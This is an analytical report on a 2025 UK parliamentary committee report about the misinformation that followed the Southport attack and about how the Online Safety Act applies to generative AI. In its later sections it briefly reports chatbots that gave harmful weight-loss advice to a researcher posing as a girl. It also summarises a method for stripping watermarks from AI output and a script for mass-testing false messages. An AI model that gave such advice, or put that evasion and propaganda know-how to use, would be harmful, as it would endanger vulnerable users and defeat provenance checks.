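# The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's 2025 report on misinformation and its findings on generative AI

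## The Southport riots, the inquiry and the Online Safety Act

*Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* is a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of eleven MPs chaired by Dame Chi Onwurah. The committee published it on 11 July 2025 as House of Commons paper HC 441, after an inquiry into the false claims that spread online following the murder of three girls in Southport, in north-west England, in July 2024. The UK's law on illegal and harmful online content is the Online Safety Act 2023. The committee's central finding on generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, audio or video on request) was that the Act was already out of date because it did not adequately address the technology.

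The select committee scrutinises the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and its associated public bodies. It takes evidence, publishes conclusions and makes recommendations, which the government must reply to but does not have to accept. For example, ministers refused when the Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked for an independent review of the government unit that monitors online disinformation.

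### The false claims after the attack

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a Taylor Swift-themed dance class for children. He killed three girls, and Full Fact's *Incorrect name for Southport stabbings suspect circulates online* reports that eight other children and two adults were injured. The police could not name the suspect because of his age, and the law on contempt of court restricted what else they could release. The Commons Home Affairs Committee later concluded that the lack of official information allowed misinformation to grow.

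*From rumours to riots* (2024), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, traces how false claims about the attacker spread. A man who said that two of his children had been at the class wrote on LinkedIn that the attacker was a migrant. An X user shared a screenshot of his post and, apparently before anyone else, named the attacker as "Ali al-Shakati", claiming that he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the previous year. According to the BBC's *How a deleted LinkedIn post was weaponised and seen by millions*, the LinkedIn post had an outsized effect on the belief that the suspect was a migrant, although its author could not have known how far it would spread. Channel3 Now, a website that presented itself as a news outlet, published the name in an article, which larger accounts then cited. Merseyside Police did not confirm that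 the name was false until about midday on 30 July. By 3pm that day, more than 18,000 X accounts had mentioned it, with over 30,000 mentions in total.

The platforms' own features showed the name to people who had not searched for it. X listed it under "Trending in the UK". TikTok suggested it as a search to people who typed "Southport", and ISD screenshotted the suggestion about nine hours after the police correction. TikTok told the committee that it had removed the suggestion on the evening it appeared and would have liked to respond faster. On the evening of 30 July, rioters attacked the Southport mosque and fought with police. Over the following days, violence broke out in other towns and cities, much of it aimed at mosques and migrants. After a judge allowed the press to identify the suspect, he was named as Axel Rudakubana, who was born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents.

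The committee relied on other people's measurements of the scale of the misinformation. Marc Owen Jones, an associate professor at Northwestern University in Qatar, submitted the larger figure of 155 million impressions on X for false or unfounded claims about the attacker between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one showing of a post to a user, so the figure doesn't directly measure how many people saw the claims. The committee took its other main figure, 420,000 views of the false name, from the *Independent* newspaper. *False Muslim identity of Southport suspect seen 420,000 times, data shows* (Hagopian, 2024) based that figure on data from the social media company Hootsuite, which found at least 4,776 posts containing the name on X, Facebook, YouTube, Quora and Reddit. Jones's figure is larger partly because he counted every false claim about the attacker, while Hootsuite looked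 only for the name.

A third number in the report, a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people, deserves much less weight. It is the sum of the followers and page likes of the accounts where the name appeared, whether or not they saw the post, and anyone who follows several of the accounts is counted more than once. Amnesty International (2025) provides a more useful comparison. It put the impressions of X posts speculating that the attacker was Muslim, a refugee or a foreigner at 27 million within the first 24 hours. If the two counts cover roughly the same posts, most of the exposure on X came after the first day, when the police had already said the name was wrong.

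It is harder to say how much of the violence all this caused. The committee wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including amplification by recommendation algorithms (the software that chooses which posts a user sees), played a key part. Some of its witnesses were more cautious. Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants compared X to a carrier pigeon and asked MPs to look at society as a whole. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, objected in written evidence that the inquiry's questions assumed far more harm from misinformation and algorithms than anyone had demonstrated. Even *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure* (Manzi and Rose, 2025), by two ISD analysts critical of the platforms, says only that the companies' slowness "may have significantly contributed" to the disorder. The committee itself conceded that researchers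 struggle to establish causal links between recommendations and harm, partly because the companies keep their algorithms secret. It asked several of them for high-level representations of these systems but did not get what it wanted. The evidence is strong that the false claim spread widely, that X and TikTok promoted it and that far-right organisers used it to gather a crowd, but nobody has measured what would have happened without it.

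### The inquiry

The inquiry opened on 20 November 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2024). The committee held four evidence sessions between January and April 2025 and received more than 80 written submissions. It first heard from groups affected by the riots, including the Muslim Council of Britain, and from researchers on online extremism. In February it questioned executives from Google, Meta, TikTok and X, and in March it questioned specialists in advertising, online safety and fact-checking. At the last session, on 29 April, it questioned Mark Bunting of Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, followed by Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then the minister for online safety, and her official Talitha Rowland.

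That final session shaped much of the report's tone. Ofcom and the minister gave conflicting accounts of how the Act applies to misinformation and chatbots. When Onwurah presented the report to the Commons on 17 July, she spoke of "confusion and contradiction at high levels" (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2025).

The committee based its recommendations on five principles: public safety, free and safe expression, responsibility, control and transparency. Under these principles, companies and government should act against misinformation that algorithms amplify, without either becoming an arbiter of truth. Platforms as well as users should be held responsible for what circulates. Users should have control over their data and feeds, and public authorities should have access to the technology.

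### How the Online Safety Act works

The Act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023, six years after the government's first consultation paper. It regulates services that have links with the UK, wherever their owners are based. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), describes the two main types. User-to-user services, such as social media, forums and dating apps, let users encounter what others have posted or shared. Search services, such as Google and Bing, let people search more than one website or database. Separate rules apply to services that publish pornography.

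Every user-to-user and search service must take steps to reduce the risk that people use it for crime, and must have systems for removing illegal material. It must act against "priority offences" without waiting for complaints. These include terrorism, child sexual abuse, racially or religiously aggravated public order offences and foreign interference. A service that children are likely to use must also protect them from material that is lawful but harmful to them, such as content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or that depicts serious violence.

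A company starts with an assessment of the risk that its users will come across such content and of what in the service's design makes that more likely. It then takes measures to reduce the risks. Ofcom publishes codes of practice that set out suitable measures, and a company that follows them counts as compliant. Ofcom judges the quality of a company's systems. When MPs pressed Bunting on whether Ofcom could stop online grooming, he answered that its job under the Act was to ensure that companies had robust processes. If a company lacks them, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to order other businesses to withdraw their services from the site or block access to it.

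Larger services have extra duties as "categorised services". A social media service that recommends content is categorised if it has more than 34 million UK users, or more than 7 million if users can reshare each other's posts. The threshold for search services is 7 million UK users. One of the extra duties is to enforce the service's own terms and conditions consistently, which can matter where a company's rules already forbid misinformation.

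None of the Online Safety Act's duties on services applied at the time of the riots. Woodhouse records that the duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on age checks at the end of July 2025, a fortnight after the committee reported. The Act is due to be fully implemented by mid-2027.

### Legal but harmful content and false communications

For adults, what the law covers depends on whether content is illegal, and most misinformation is legal. An earlier version of the legislation covered more, but Bunting told MPs in the April session (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that the previous government had removed legal material that might harm adults from its scope, and other forms of misinformation with it. *The Online Safety Act must go further* (Onwurah, 2025) attributes the gap partly to concern for freedom of expression and partly to the difficulty of defining truth. Both make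 it hard to regulate a breaking rumour. On the afternoon of 29 July no company could have known for certain that the name was wrong, and a legal duty to suppress unverified claims would also have applied to people who were guessing correctly. The committee recognised these difficulties. It proposed that platforms should assess the risks of lawful falsehoods and reduce the reach of claims that fact-checkers had found misleading, where these could cause significant harm, but it did not ask for a power to remove them.

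Without such a duty, a company can identify misinformation as a danger in its own risk assessment and still have no obligation under the Act to address it. Onwurah asked Bunting whether this amounted to a safe harbour for platforms. He replied that much of the content that circulated in August 2024 was illegal, but he accepted, with one small caveat, that the claim that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant lay outside the Act.

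The caveat was the false communications offence in section 179. A person commits it by sending a message that conveys information they know to be false, with the intention of causing non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience, and without a reasonable excuse. Each of these conditions narrows it. Someone who passed on the name "Ali al-Shakati" because they believed it committed no offence under this section, however much damage followed. Someone who invented it would be guilty only if they also meant to cause harm, and a prosecutor would have to prove that. According to the committee's report, police arrested one X user under section 179 after Southport, and the case ended without a charge for lack of evidence. (In the April session Onwurah had said that the person stood trial and won an acquittal.)

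A platform has a harder task than a prosecutor, because it has to infer the sender's state of mind from a post. X asked Ofcom for clear examples of the offence, but Ofcom declined, saying that examples would lead companies to apply it with too little nuance. Bunting admitted to MPs that companies would not find such messages easy to identify and that there was little case law to learn from. He also said the offence was less urgent than other work, such as tackling child sexual exploitation.

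### Whether the Act would have changed events in 2024

The committee concluded that full enforcement of the Act would have made little difference in the summer of 2024. It cited the gap in the Act's coverage of lawful misinformation and the platforms' own evidence. Onwurah wrote in an article for Full Fact that the companies said they would not have behaved differently under the Act. According to the report, however, representatives of Meta, TikTok and X were unable to say whether or how the Act would have changed their response. This is weaker evidence, because the representatives did not concede that the Act would have made no difference.

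Ofcom disagreed with the finding in part. Bunting said firms would have had to answer for whether they had properly assessed the risk of such events, had crisis procedures in place and had used them well. He added that Ofcom was preparing proposals for crisis response protocols because of what had happened. Baroness Jones went further, saying the Act would have made a "real difference" because Ofcom could have insisted that companies take illegal posts down. She was describing a more direct power than the one Bunting had set out an hour earlier, though a company with working removal systems might well have taken down the same posts.

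Steve Race, a Labour member of the committee, then asked Jones whether it would have been illegal to post the claim that had driven so much of the disorder, that the attacker was an asylum seeker who had come by boat. Jones did not say that it would have been. She replied that there were lessons to learn, and that Ofcom had to be confident that something was illegal before it could intervene. A few minutes later she told Onwurah that the illegal harms code and the children's code did cover misinformation. Rowland tried to reconcile the two answers by explaining that some misinformation is illegal because it incites violence or hatred, or forms part of a foreign state's interference, while some is legal but harmful to children.

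The committee's argument about the false identity is stronger than that of Ofcom and the minister, neither of whom named a duty that would have made X or TikTok stop promoting the name to adults. Hostile posts about migrants as such raise a similar problem, because immigration status is not a protected characteristic. But the committee goes too far when it extends its finding from misleading claims to the whole online environment that helped to incite the violence. It accepts in its footnotes that the duties on illegal content would have applied to explicit calls for violence, attacks on property and racial hatred. There was a great deal of such material. By its own account to the committee, Meta alone removed 24,000 posts for breaking its rules on violence and incitement. It did so with no duty under the Act in force, so it is hard to know how much a legal duty would have added there. A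 duty is more likely to have made a difference on services that did less voluntarily, and Ofcom had found the industry's response uneven.

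## Which generative AI services the Act covered in 2025

In 2025 the Online Safety Act regulated AI-generated content that users shared on a regulated service, so a company such as Meta had to deal with AI-generated posts as it would with any other posts. The Act regulated the tools that generated the content only if they had certain features. A chatbot that did nothing but talk to one person at a time had none of them, so the Act did not require the company running it to assess, for example, whether it might encourage a child to self-harm.

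In written evidence to the committee dated 11 April, Ofcom (2025) distinguished AI-generated content from AI tools. It explained that regulated services had to treat AI-generated content shared on them in the same way as human content, while the Act "can also apply directly" to AI tools, depending on what the tools let people do. The witnesses at the committee's last hearing were less careful about this distinction, and much of the dispute that followed came from answering questions about AI services with information about AI output.

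### The evidence of 29 April 2025

At a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee session, Allison Gardner, a Labour member, asked Ofcom's Mark Bunting how the regulator was responding to generative AI. He said the Act was technology-neutral, so it treated AI content that was illegal or harmful to children like any other such content. He was less sure which AI services it covered. The legal position was "not entirely clear or it is complex" in some areas, he said, giving as examples chatbots and character services, which imitate a real or fictional person. Ofcom thought the Act covered these "in some circumstances but not necessarily all circumstances". He said that simply chatting with a chatbot was "probably not a form of interaction captured by the Act".

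Onwurah then asked Bunting to confirm that "large language models, ChatGPT, and so forth" were not in any of the categories of system that the Act made Ofcom responsible for. He did, and added that the Act would capture the models' output where people shared it. She said that this seemed to be a large gap, and he agreed.

He agreed too readily about ChatGPT. The Act places duties on services, not on the large language models inside them, but ChatGPT is a service that people use directly, and it had a search function. Five months earlier, Ofcom had told companies in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) that a tool providing live results from the internet was a search service under the Act.

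Baroness Jones gave evidence after him. Gardner told her that the Act did not cover generative AI, and that Ofcom had no powers over systems that create deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people). Jones disagreed. "We think the Online Safety Act does cover generative AI," she said, because it was designed to be technology-neutral. When Onwurah asked how the Act covered it, Jones talked about identifying posts "from wherever they originate", rather than the systems Gardner had raised.

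Onwurah said the Act covered what generative AI produced, but not a service such as ChatGPT. Jones did not dispute this. She said services had to "qualify" under the Act, but a lot of AI-generated posts came under it because of the way people shared them. In its report, the committee quoted Jones's first answer but not this one.

Talitha Rowland, the official beside her, was more exact. Citing Ofcom's letter, she said that a service with a sharing or forwarding function could count as user-to-user even if it was not a social media platform. Separate rules would cover a chatbot that produced pornography and a service that searched "one or more websites" (strictly, it has to be more than one). She said the coverage was "not totally comprehensive", but that it was wrong to suggest the Act did not capture these services at all. Her evidence was close to what Bunting had told Gardner about chatbots,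 and the committee used it only in a footnote.

### Seven cases under the law of 2025

Ofcom had written its letter after two incidents. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Users of a chatbot platform had also created chatbots that imitated real people, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British children who had died.

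The tests in the letter come from the Act's definitions of user-to-user services, search services and publishers of pornography. Under section 3 of the Online Safety Act 2023, a service is user-to-user if it lets users share content with each other, even if nobody does so and no matter how small a part of the service sharing is. A chatbot that lets users share its answers with other users therefore qualifies.

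Ministers used the same tests. On 21 July 2025, ten days after the committee reported, a member of the House of Lords asked the government how the Act applied to chatbot providers and whether children's safety required further guidance or legislation. The answer of 4 August, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed AI services that let users share content or that search live websites, services that offer user-made chatbots, and services that display pornography. In November, the minister Kanishka Narayan repeated the sharing and search tests in another answer on Parallel Parliament. Neither answer mentioned chatbots that met none of these tests.

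The table applies the tests to seven cases. It assumes that each service has links with the UK and that no exemption applies.

| Case | Did the provider have duties under the Act? | Did the duties extend to what the AI produced? |
|---|---|---|
| Private chatbot with no web search | No | Only if a user posted it on a regulated service |
| Chatbot that searches live websites | Yes, as a search service, though some providers could dispute this | Probably, for answers based on a search |
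| Site where users publish their own chatbots | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Yes, in Ofcom's view |
| Chatbot built into a social network | Yes, because the network is a user-to-user service | Yes for answers that users share, doubtful for private replies |
| AI image posted on Facebook | Yes, Meta did | Yes, if the image was illegal or harmful to children |
| AI summary in a search engine | Yes, as a search service | Yes, if the summary was illegal or harmful to children |
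| Pornography generator | Yes, to check users' ages | Yes for images, video and audio, but not for text alone |

Private chatbots are the clearest gap. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* gives the example of Replika, which offers users an AI girlfriend, and compares it to a game in which players never meet one another. Coverage does not depend on how dangerous the conversation is. If a companion app composed a message encouraging self-harm for a child in private, its provider would have no duty to protect the child from it, although a forum that children use would have such duties if a person posted the same message there.

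The Act treats a chatbot character differently when another user has designed it. Under section 55, content that a user generates with an automated tool counts as that user's content if others may encounter it. Ofcom therefore treats anything a user-made chatbot produces as user-generated. If two characters ran on the same model and sent the same message, the Act would regulate only the one that a user had made and published.

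A social network's own chatbot is harder to classify. Under section 55, a bot counts as a user only if the service provider does not control it, so an assistant run by the network is not a user. Taylor Wessing notes that the duties on user-to-user services apply to user-generated content, and doubts whether a provider's own chatbot produces any. On this view, the network might have to consider the chatbot in its risk assessment without having to act on its replies. Ofcom did not address private replies of this kind in its letter. Data protection law, which the Information Commissioner enforces, may apply to them, though it concerns the use of personal information. The Commissioner, John Edwards, told the committee that his office had acted over Snapchat's chatbot because the company did not appear to have done enough to assess the chatbot's potential impact. Snapchat later satisfied him that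 it had.

Whether the Act covers a chatbot that searches the web depends partly on who controls the search engine. Under section 229, a service does not "include" a search engine if whoever controls the engine controls no other part of the service. A chatbot company that buys its results from a separate search company could therefore argue that its service does not include one. That argument looks weak because Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* classes DuckDuckGo and Ecosia as search services, although they rely mainly on other companies' indexes. The duties on search services apply to what the search engine presents in response to a request, so they probably do not cover answers that a chatbot generates entirely from its training, even if they cover other answers in the same conversation.

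Ofcom's position on search summaries is clearer. It counts AI tools that "modify, augment or facilitate" the delivery of results on an existing search engine as part of a search service. This covers Google's AI Overviews, which the committee criticised for giving inaccurate IQ figures for different nationalities and ethnicities. The Act would still have done little about those figures. They were false and reflected racist ideas, but a false statistic is not usually illegal, and the Act has no general category of misinformation that is harmful to children. Because AI content is treated like human content, a misleading but lawful AI image on Facebook also falls outside the duties for adults.

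The Act places a narrow duty on providers whose own tools generate pornography. They must use highly effective age checks so that children cannot normally see the material. According to Ofcom's overview, this duty excludes text-only content, so it would not cover a chatbot that writes sexual stories. The duties on illegal content apply only to user-to-user and search services, so they do not cover a generator with no sharing or search function. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, an article by the law firm Katten, reports that Ofcom fined an AI "nudification" site, which makes clothed people in photographs appear naked, for inadequate age checks.

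To treat content as illegal, a company must have grounds to infer all the elements of an offence, which usually include a state of mind. This is a problem whenever a chatbot composes the content. Taylor Wessing notes that the Act allows bot-generated content to amount to an offence but does not settle whose intention counts. A chatbot that invents a false accusation does not know that it is false in the way that the false communications offence requires. This difficulty does not arise under the duties to protect children, which depend on the content's effect and not on its author's intention.

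### Regulated and categorised services

The committee's account of the law, in paragraphs 70 and 71 of its report, contains a mistake. The committee says the Act's high-risk categories, listed in a footnote as 1, 2A and 2B, do not explicitly include AI platforms. According to the next footnote, an AI platform that lets users share content "will be covered as a user-to-user service (Category 1)", and one that searches several websites will fall into Category 2A.

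A service can be regulated under the Act without being categorised. A user-to-user or search service is regulated if it has links with the UK and is not exempt. It has such links if it has a significant number of UK users, if it targets the UK market, or if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to think its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. There is no minimum size, and Ofcom estimates that the Act applies to more than 100,000 services.

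A regulated service becomes categorised only if it also meets the thresholds in the Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B regulations (2025). An AI site where users share images has duties on illegal content whatever its size. It would enter Category 1 only if it used an algorithm to recommend users' content and had, at least, more than 7 million monthly UK users. Category 2B requires more than 3 million users and private messaging between them. Ofcom told the committee in written evidence that it expected most regulated services to remain uncategorised.

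The Act's categories depend on a service's size and features, not its risk. In an earlier chapter, the committee criticised the Act's focus on size and asked for a new category for "small but risky" platforms. When the committee reported in July 2025, the categories were still empty because Ofcom had not published its register of the services in them. Ofcom had told the committee to expect the register in the summer of 2025, but the law firm Bristows later gave the planned date as July 2026. The Act already covered Facebook in July 2025, so a service did not have to be categorised to be covered.

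The committee's main finding holds despite the mistake, because a private chatbot with no search function is not a regulated service and so cannot be a categorised one. But the committee made this gap look wider than it was. Readers of paragraph 70 could conclude that AI services outside the categories had no duties, when any chatbot site with a sharing function had to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content from March 2025. The footnote could also mislead readers by implying that a small site of this kind would take on the extra duties of the largest platforms.

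The committee's explanation of the gap is also doubtful. It argued that the Act fails on generative AI because it regulates "at a technology and content level" instead of by principles or outcomes. But the definitions of user-to-user and search services name no particular technology. Parliament defined these services by whether users can encounter each other's content or search several websites. Private chatbots allow neither, so they fall outside the definitions.

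Paragraph 71 is more accurate. The committee was right that the Act contains no measures to identify AI-generated content, and none specifically about deepfakes. It then introduced a quotation from Jones, who claimed that the Act covers generative AI, with "Despite this", as though the two points were incompatible. They are compatible if she was talking about posts, because a company can have a duty to remove an illegal deepfake without having a duty to label it as AI-generated.

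### "Contradiction and confusion"

In paragraph 75 the committee said it was concerned at "what appears to be contradiction and confusion between regulators and government" about the Act. It expected senior Ofcom officials and ministers to be "fully aligned", particularly on misinformation and generative AI.

The witnesses did contradict each other on misinformation. Bunting had accepted that the Act did not deal with the central false claim about the Southport attacker, while Jones maintained that Ofcom's codes covered misinformation. They contradicted each other much less on generative AI. Both said that the Act applied to AI content that users shared, and both accepted, Jones only under questioning, that it did not automatically apply to a service such as ChatGPT. Rowland took her account of the law from Ofcom's own letter.

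"Confusion" better describes what the committee heard about AI. Jones's first answer gave the impression that the Act covered AI services in general. Bunting's answer about ChatGPT was hard to reconcile with Ofcom's letter. He also told MPs that the law on chatbots was unclear, whereas Jones and Rowland acknowledged that the Act's coverage had limits but expressed no doubt about where they lay. The committee also said that Ofcom at times appeared complacent about public safety online. This part of the transcript shows little sign of that, since Bunting raised the problem with chatbots before any MP did.

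Others outside Parliament found Ofcom's position just as hard to follow. The day after the hearing, The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025) reported a charity's complaint that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the Act's duties on illegal content at all. The complaint was partly unfair, because Ofcom had explained in its letter that chatbots with sharing or search functions could. But it had not said which chatbots fell outside the Act. In November 2025 Bunting was still describing Ofcom's approach as "case by case", as Figueiredo (2025) reported in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*.

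Ofcom explained on 18 December 2025, in *AI chatbots and online regulation*, that the Act does not regulate a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. The definitions had not changed since April, so Ofcom could have told the committee this then.

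## The committee's argument for new legislation on generative AI

In the third chapter of its report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee argued that generative AI systems produce falsehoods by accident and make deliberately deceptive material cheap to produce. It also argued that AI material added to the unrest of 2024, and that the Online Safety Act does not deal effectively with these risks. It concluded that the government should legislate for "generative AI platforms", a term it did not define.

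### Falsehoods by accident

A "hallucination" is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. The committee reported estimated hallucination rates ranging from 0.7 to 79 per cent. It took these figures from a cloud-computing consultancy's blog, an infographics website and a *Forbes* news article, and did not cite the tests behind them.

The range is so wide because the tests measure different things. The lowest figure matches a score on a leaderboard run by the software company Vectara, where a model summarises a short document and loses marks for adding anything that isn't in it. The highest matches a result OpenAI published in April 2025 for o4-mini, a small model answering difficult factual questions from memory. Neither number measures how often an ordinary user gets a false answer, and companies have since replaced the models.

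The same passage cites tests in which chatbots gave false or hateful answers to 78 to 80 of 100 prompts on sensitive subjects. In one test, from January 2023, the ratings company NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write about false narratives it had supplied. This test measures whether a chatbot will help someone who wants misinformation, so it is poor evidence of accidental error.

Google's AI Overviews are a better example because they are a real product with a very large audience. Google's representative told MPs that the false IQ figures broke the company's policies and that the feature was "experimental". The committee found press reports that errors continued a year after the launch, including one that the feature gave the year as 2024 in May 2025. These cases show that false answers reach the public, but not how many people believe them or are harmed by them.

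### The cost of deliberate deception

The committee relied mainly on two witnesses for the claim that AI makes deception cheap. One was Logically, a company that uses AI to monitor online narratives, which said that someone could spend as little as $400 to build a system that analyses users' sentiment, imitates social media profiles and tailors messages to particular audiences. Logically has a commercial interest in the threat looking serious, but its figure is plausible. Business Insider's *A developer built a 'propaganda machine' using OpenAI tech* (2023) describes CounterCloud, a demonstration that took its developer two months to build and cost less than $400 a month to run. If Logically had CounterCloud in mind, the committee mistook a monthly running cost for the price of building the system.

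CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compared the cost of propaganda written by people and by language models. A propagandist who uses a model still has to pay someone to check its output and discard what is unusable. CSET estimated that a model is as cheap as a human writer once roughly 25 per cent of its output is usable. This suggests that a provider's safeguards would have to push the usable share below that level to make the model more expensive than a person. If 75 per cent of a model's output were usable and new safeguards blocked half of that, 37.5 per cent would remain, and the model would still be cheaper.

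The other witness was Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's hearing in January 2025, he said someone could build a "very basic script" that would ask an AI model for 1,000 versions of a false message, post them, see which drew the most engagement and use the results to write better ones. He gave no example of anyone using such a script. He also argued that social media had already cut the cost of spreading one more message to zero, and that generative AI now did the same for the cost of producing it.

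The Free Speech Union disagreed about distribution, arguing that the hardest part of a disinformation campaign is reaching a large audience, which takes resources and infrastructure that AI tools do little to provide. Marianna Spring, the BBC's disinformation correspondent, gave evidence that partly supports this. She told MPs that most of the deepfakes she had investigated over the previous year worked only because algorithms recommended them widely to people who were ready to believe them. One was a fake recording of London mayor Sadiq Khan talking about a pro-Palestinian march, and it appeared to worsen tensions offline.

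The Free Speech Union overstates the obstacle, because recommendation algorithms distribute posts that attract engagement for free, and Ahmed's script would search for those posts. But if Spring is right, regulating recommendation algorithms would do more to limit deepfakes than regulating the tools that make them.

The Free Speech Union also called the actual impact of AI-generated disinformation "highly questionable". It cited research on the 2016 US election that found false news circulated mainly within small groups of committed partisans. That research predates today's generative AI, so it casts some doubt on the committee's claim but does not refute it. The committee cited the Free Speech Union's submission three times in the chapter to support statements about AI's dangers, but never mentioned its doubts.

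### AI material in the 2024 unrest

There is little evidence that AI contributed to the unrest. The committee's strongest example is a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. The Board examined three posts from the time of the riots, two of which contained "likely AI-generated" images. One showed a giant man in a union jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men, and the other showed Muslim men chasing a blonde toddler in a union jack T-shirt. Meta had left both up, and the Board overturned its decisions.

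Few people would have mistaken the giant for a real person. The images were objectionable because they expressed hatred, and they would have been equally objectionable if drawn by hand. Labelling them as AI-generated would have changed little. They also appeared on a platform that the Act regulates, so they are not evidence that it covers too few services. The Free Speech Union said people used such images because they are cheap illustrations and algorithms favour posts with pictures.

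The other example is Channel3Now, the website that published the false name. Stephanie Lamy, a disinformation analyst, noticed that its article mixed the name with genuine police statements. She thought the site was probably using generative AI to collect material from news and social media, which would make it vulnerable to "bad data". A careless human writer could have produced the same mixture. Even if Lamy was right, the name had apparently come from an X user, so the AI would only have repeated the falsehood.

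The committee reported further suspicions about the site in other chapters. The company Logically thought the site resembled Russian methods of laundering information, and the investigative group CheckMyAds thought Google had probably helped the site earn advertising money from the false story. Both explanations could be true whether or not AI was involved.

The committee did not estimate how much of the misleading material AI had produced, and its evidence would not have allowed it to. The central false claim of that summer needed only a LinkedIn post, a screenshot and an invented name. The committee had a stronger case when it said it was worried about future crises, since convincing fakes are becoming cheaper to produce. But this is a prediction, and the events of 2024 do little to support it.

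### The recommendations

The main recommendation is in paragraph 76. The committee asked for legislation that would bring AI platforms into line with other high-risk online services and require them to:

- assess the risks of different prompts and outputs and report them to Ofcom, including the risk that the platform will produce or circulate illegal, harmful or misleading material;
- tell Ofcom how the model selects content, how it handles sensitive topics and what guardrails it has against material that is illegal or harmful to children;
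- let users give feedback, make complaints and flag outputs;
- prevent children from accessing inappropriate or harmful outputs.

Only the duty to protect children directly limits what a platform may show. The committee did not say what companies would have to do about the other risks they found. In paragraph 49, on online services in general, it asked Ofcom and the government to confirm that services must act on every risk in their assessments, even if Ofcom's codes do not mention it. The committee did not say whether this would apply to AI platforms. The duty to protect children also needs clearer limits, because the committee did not define "inappropriate" and used "harmful" broadly enough to include misinformation.

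The chapter omits some of the best evidence for protecting children. Ahmed told the committee that his researchers had posed as a young girl who wanted to lose weight. One AI platform suggested heroin, another suggested swallowing a tapeworm egg, and another wrote a diet plan of 800 calories a day. Joe Whittaker, who researches extremism at Swansea University, said at the same hearing that the guardrails on AI systems depended entirely on self-regulation. He thought ChatGPT's had improved, but he wanted them to have government approval.

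In paragraph 77 the committee asked the government to make AI providers give independent online safety researchers information about their internal decision-making processes, training datasets, optimisation objectives, safety mechanisms and guardrails. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for researchers to get information only from services that the Online Safety Act regulates, which leaves out private chatbots. The committee's own evidence was weak and relied on a consultancy's blog, which is a good argument for this recommendation. With such access, researchers could study how often a product misleads its users and give the next inquiry better evidence.

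In paragraph 19, the committee recommended that Ofcom's planned crisis response protocol cover AI platforms as well as social media, search and messaging services. Companies would have to slow the spread of harmful misinformation "without censoring lawful speech". Full Fact's *An Urgent Call for Action* (2025) points out that Ofcom was consulting only on how platforms should respond to crises involving certain illegal content. Ofcom has no power to impose a protocol on a chatbot that the Act does not regulate, so for private chatbots this recommendation depends on the legislation proposed in paragraph 76.

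### Labels and watermarks that cannot be removed

In paragraph 78 the committee asked the government to help develop technology that detects AI-generated media. It also wanted the law to require AI platforms, and other platforms that use generative AI, to label such media automatically with metadata and "visible watermarks that cannot be removed". Google told the committee that it was committed to marking every image its tools generated. But there is a case for some kind of legal duty, because ISD said that platforms often failed to label AI content even when their own policies required it.

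No known method can guarantee that a label stays in place. Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture, and a screenshot does not copy it. People can crop out a visible mark or paint over it with another AI tool. Hidden watermarks are harder to remove. They alter an image's pixels, or a model's choice of words, in a statistical pattern that a detector can recognise.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that even these have limits. They assumed an attacker who can make small random changes that often preserve the output's quality, and who can judge whether a changed version is as good as the original. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality holds, and repeats this many times. Only a small share of all possible good outputs can carry the watermark, because otherwise the detector would also flag a lot of human work. After enough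 changes, the text is close to a random choice from all the good outputs, so the watermark has probably gone. The attacker does not need to know how the watermark works. The researchers used this method to remove three existing watermarks from text.

A duty on platforms would also miss people who run AI on their own computers. King's College London's *AI propaganda factories* explains that anyone can download a model whose parameters are public, change how it behaves and run it without relying on a company. A serious propagandist could therefore avoid the watermark. Labels would be more useful against casual deception, such as when someone shares a realistic fake without knowing what it is. Companies could meet a standard of "difficult to remove".

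A label also shows where an image came from, not whether its message is true. The Free Speech Union noted that small businesses use AI for advertising graphics and that Amnesty International used AI images in reports on unrest in Colombia without meaning to mislead anyone. Under the committee's proposal, these images would carry the same label as a malicious deepfake, while a false claim written by a person would carry none.

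### A false name from a private chatbot

Suppose someone attacks a group of children and the police cannot name the suspect. A man asks a chatbot with no web search who did it. The model finished training months earlier and has no information about the attack, but it answers with a name that belongs to nobody. The man believes the answer and posts the name on X.

Under the law in 2025, the chatbot's provider had no duties, and X's duties did not cover the post because the man believed the name was correct.

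Extending the Act's existing duties to the chatbot would not require the provider to stop it from giving adults the false name, because those duties concern only illegal content and content harmful to children. The extension would make a difference if the chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm.

The committee's reference to "misleading" content comes closer to covering this case, because the provider would have to tell Ofcom about the risk that its model invents names after breaking news. But paragraph 76 would require only an assessment, and the provider would not have to make the model answer "I don't know". A watermark would not help either, because the man typed the name into his own post. The committee's separate proposals for social media might lead X to show the post to fewer people, but only after fact-checkers had examined the claim.

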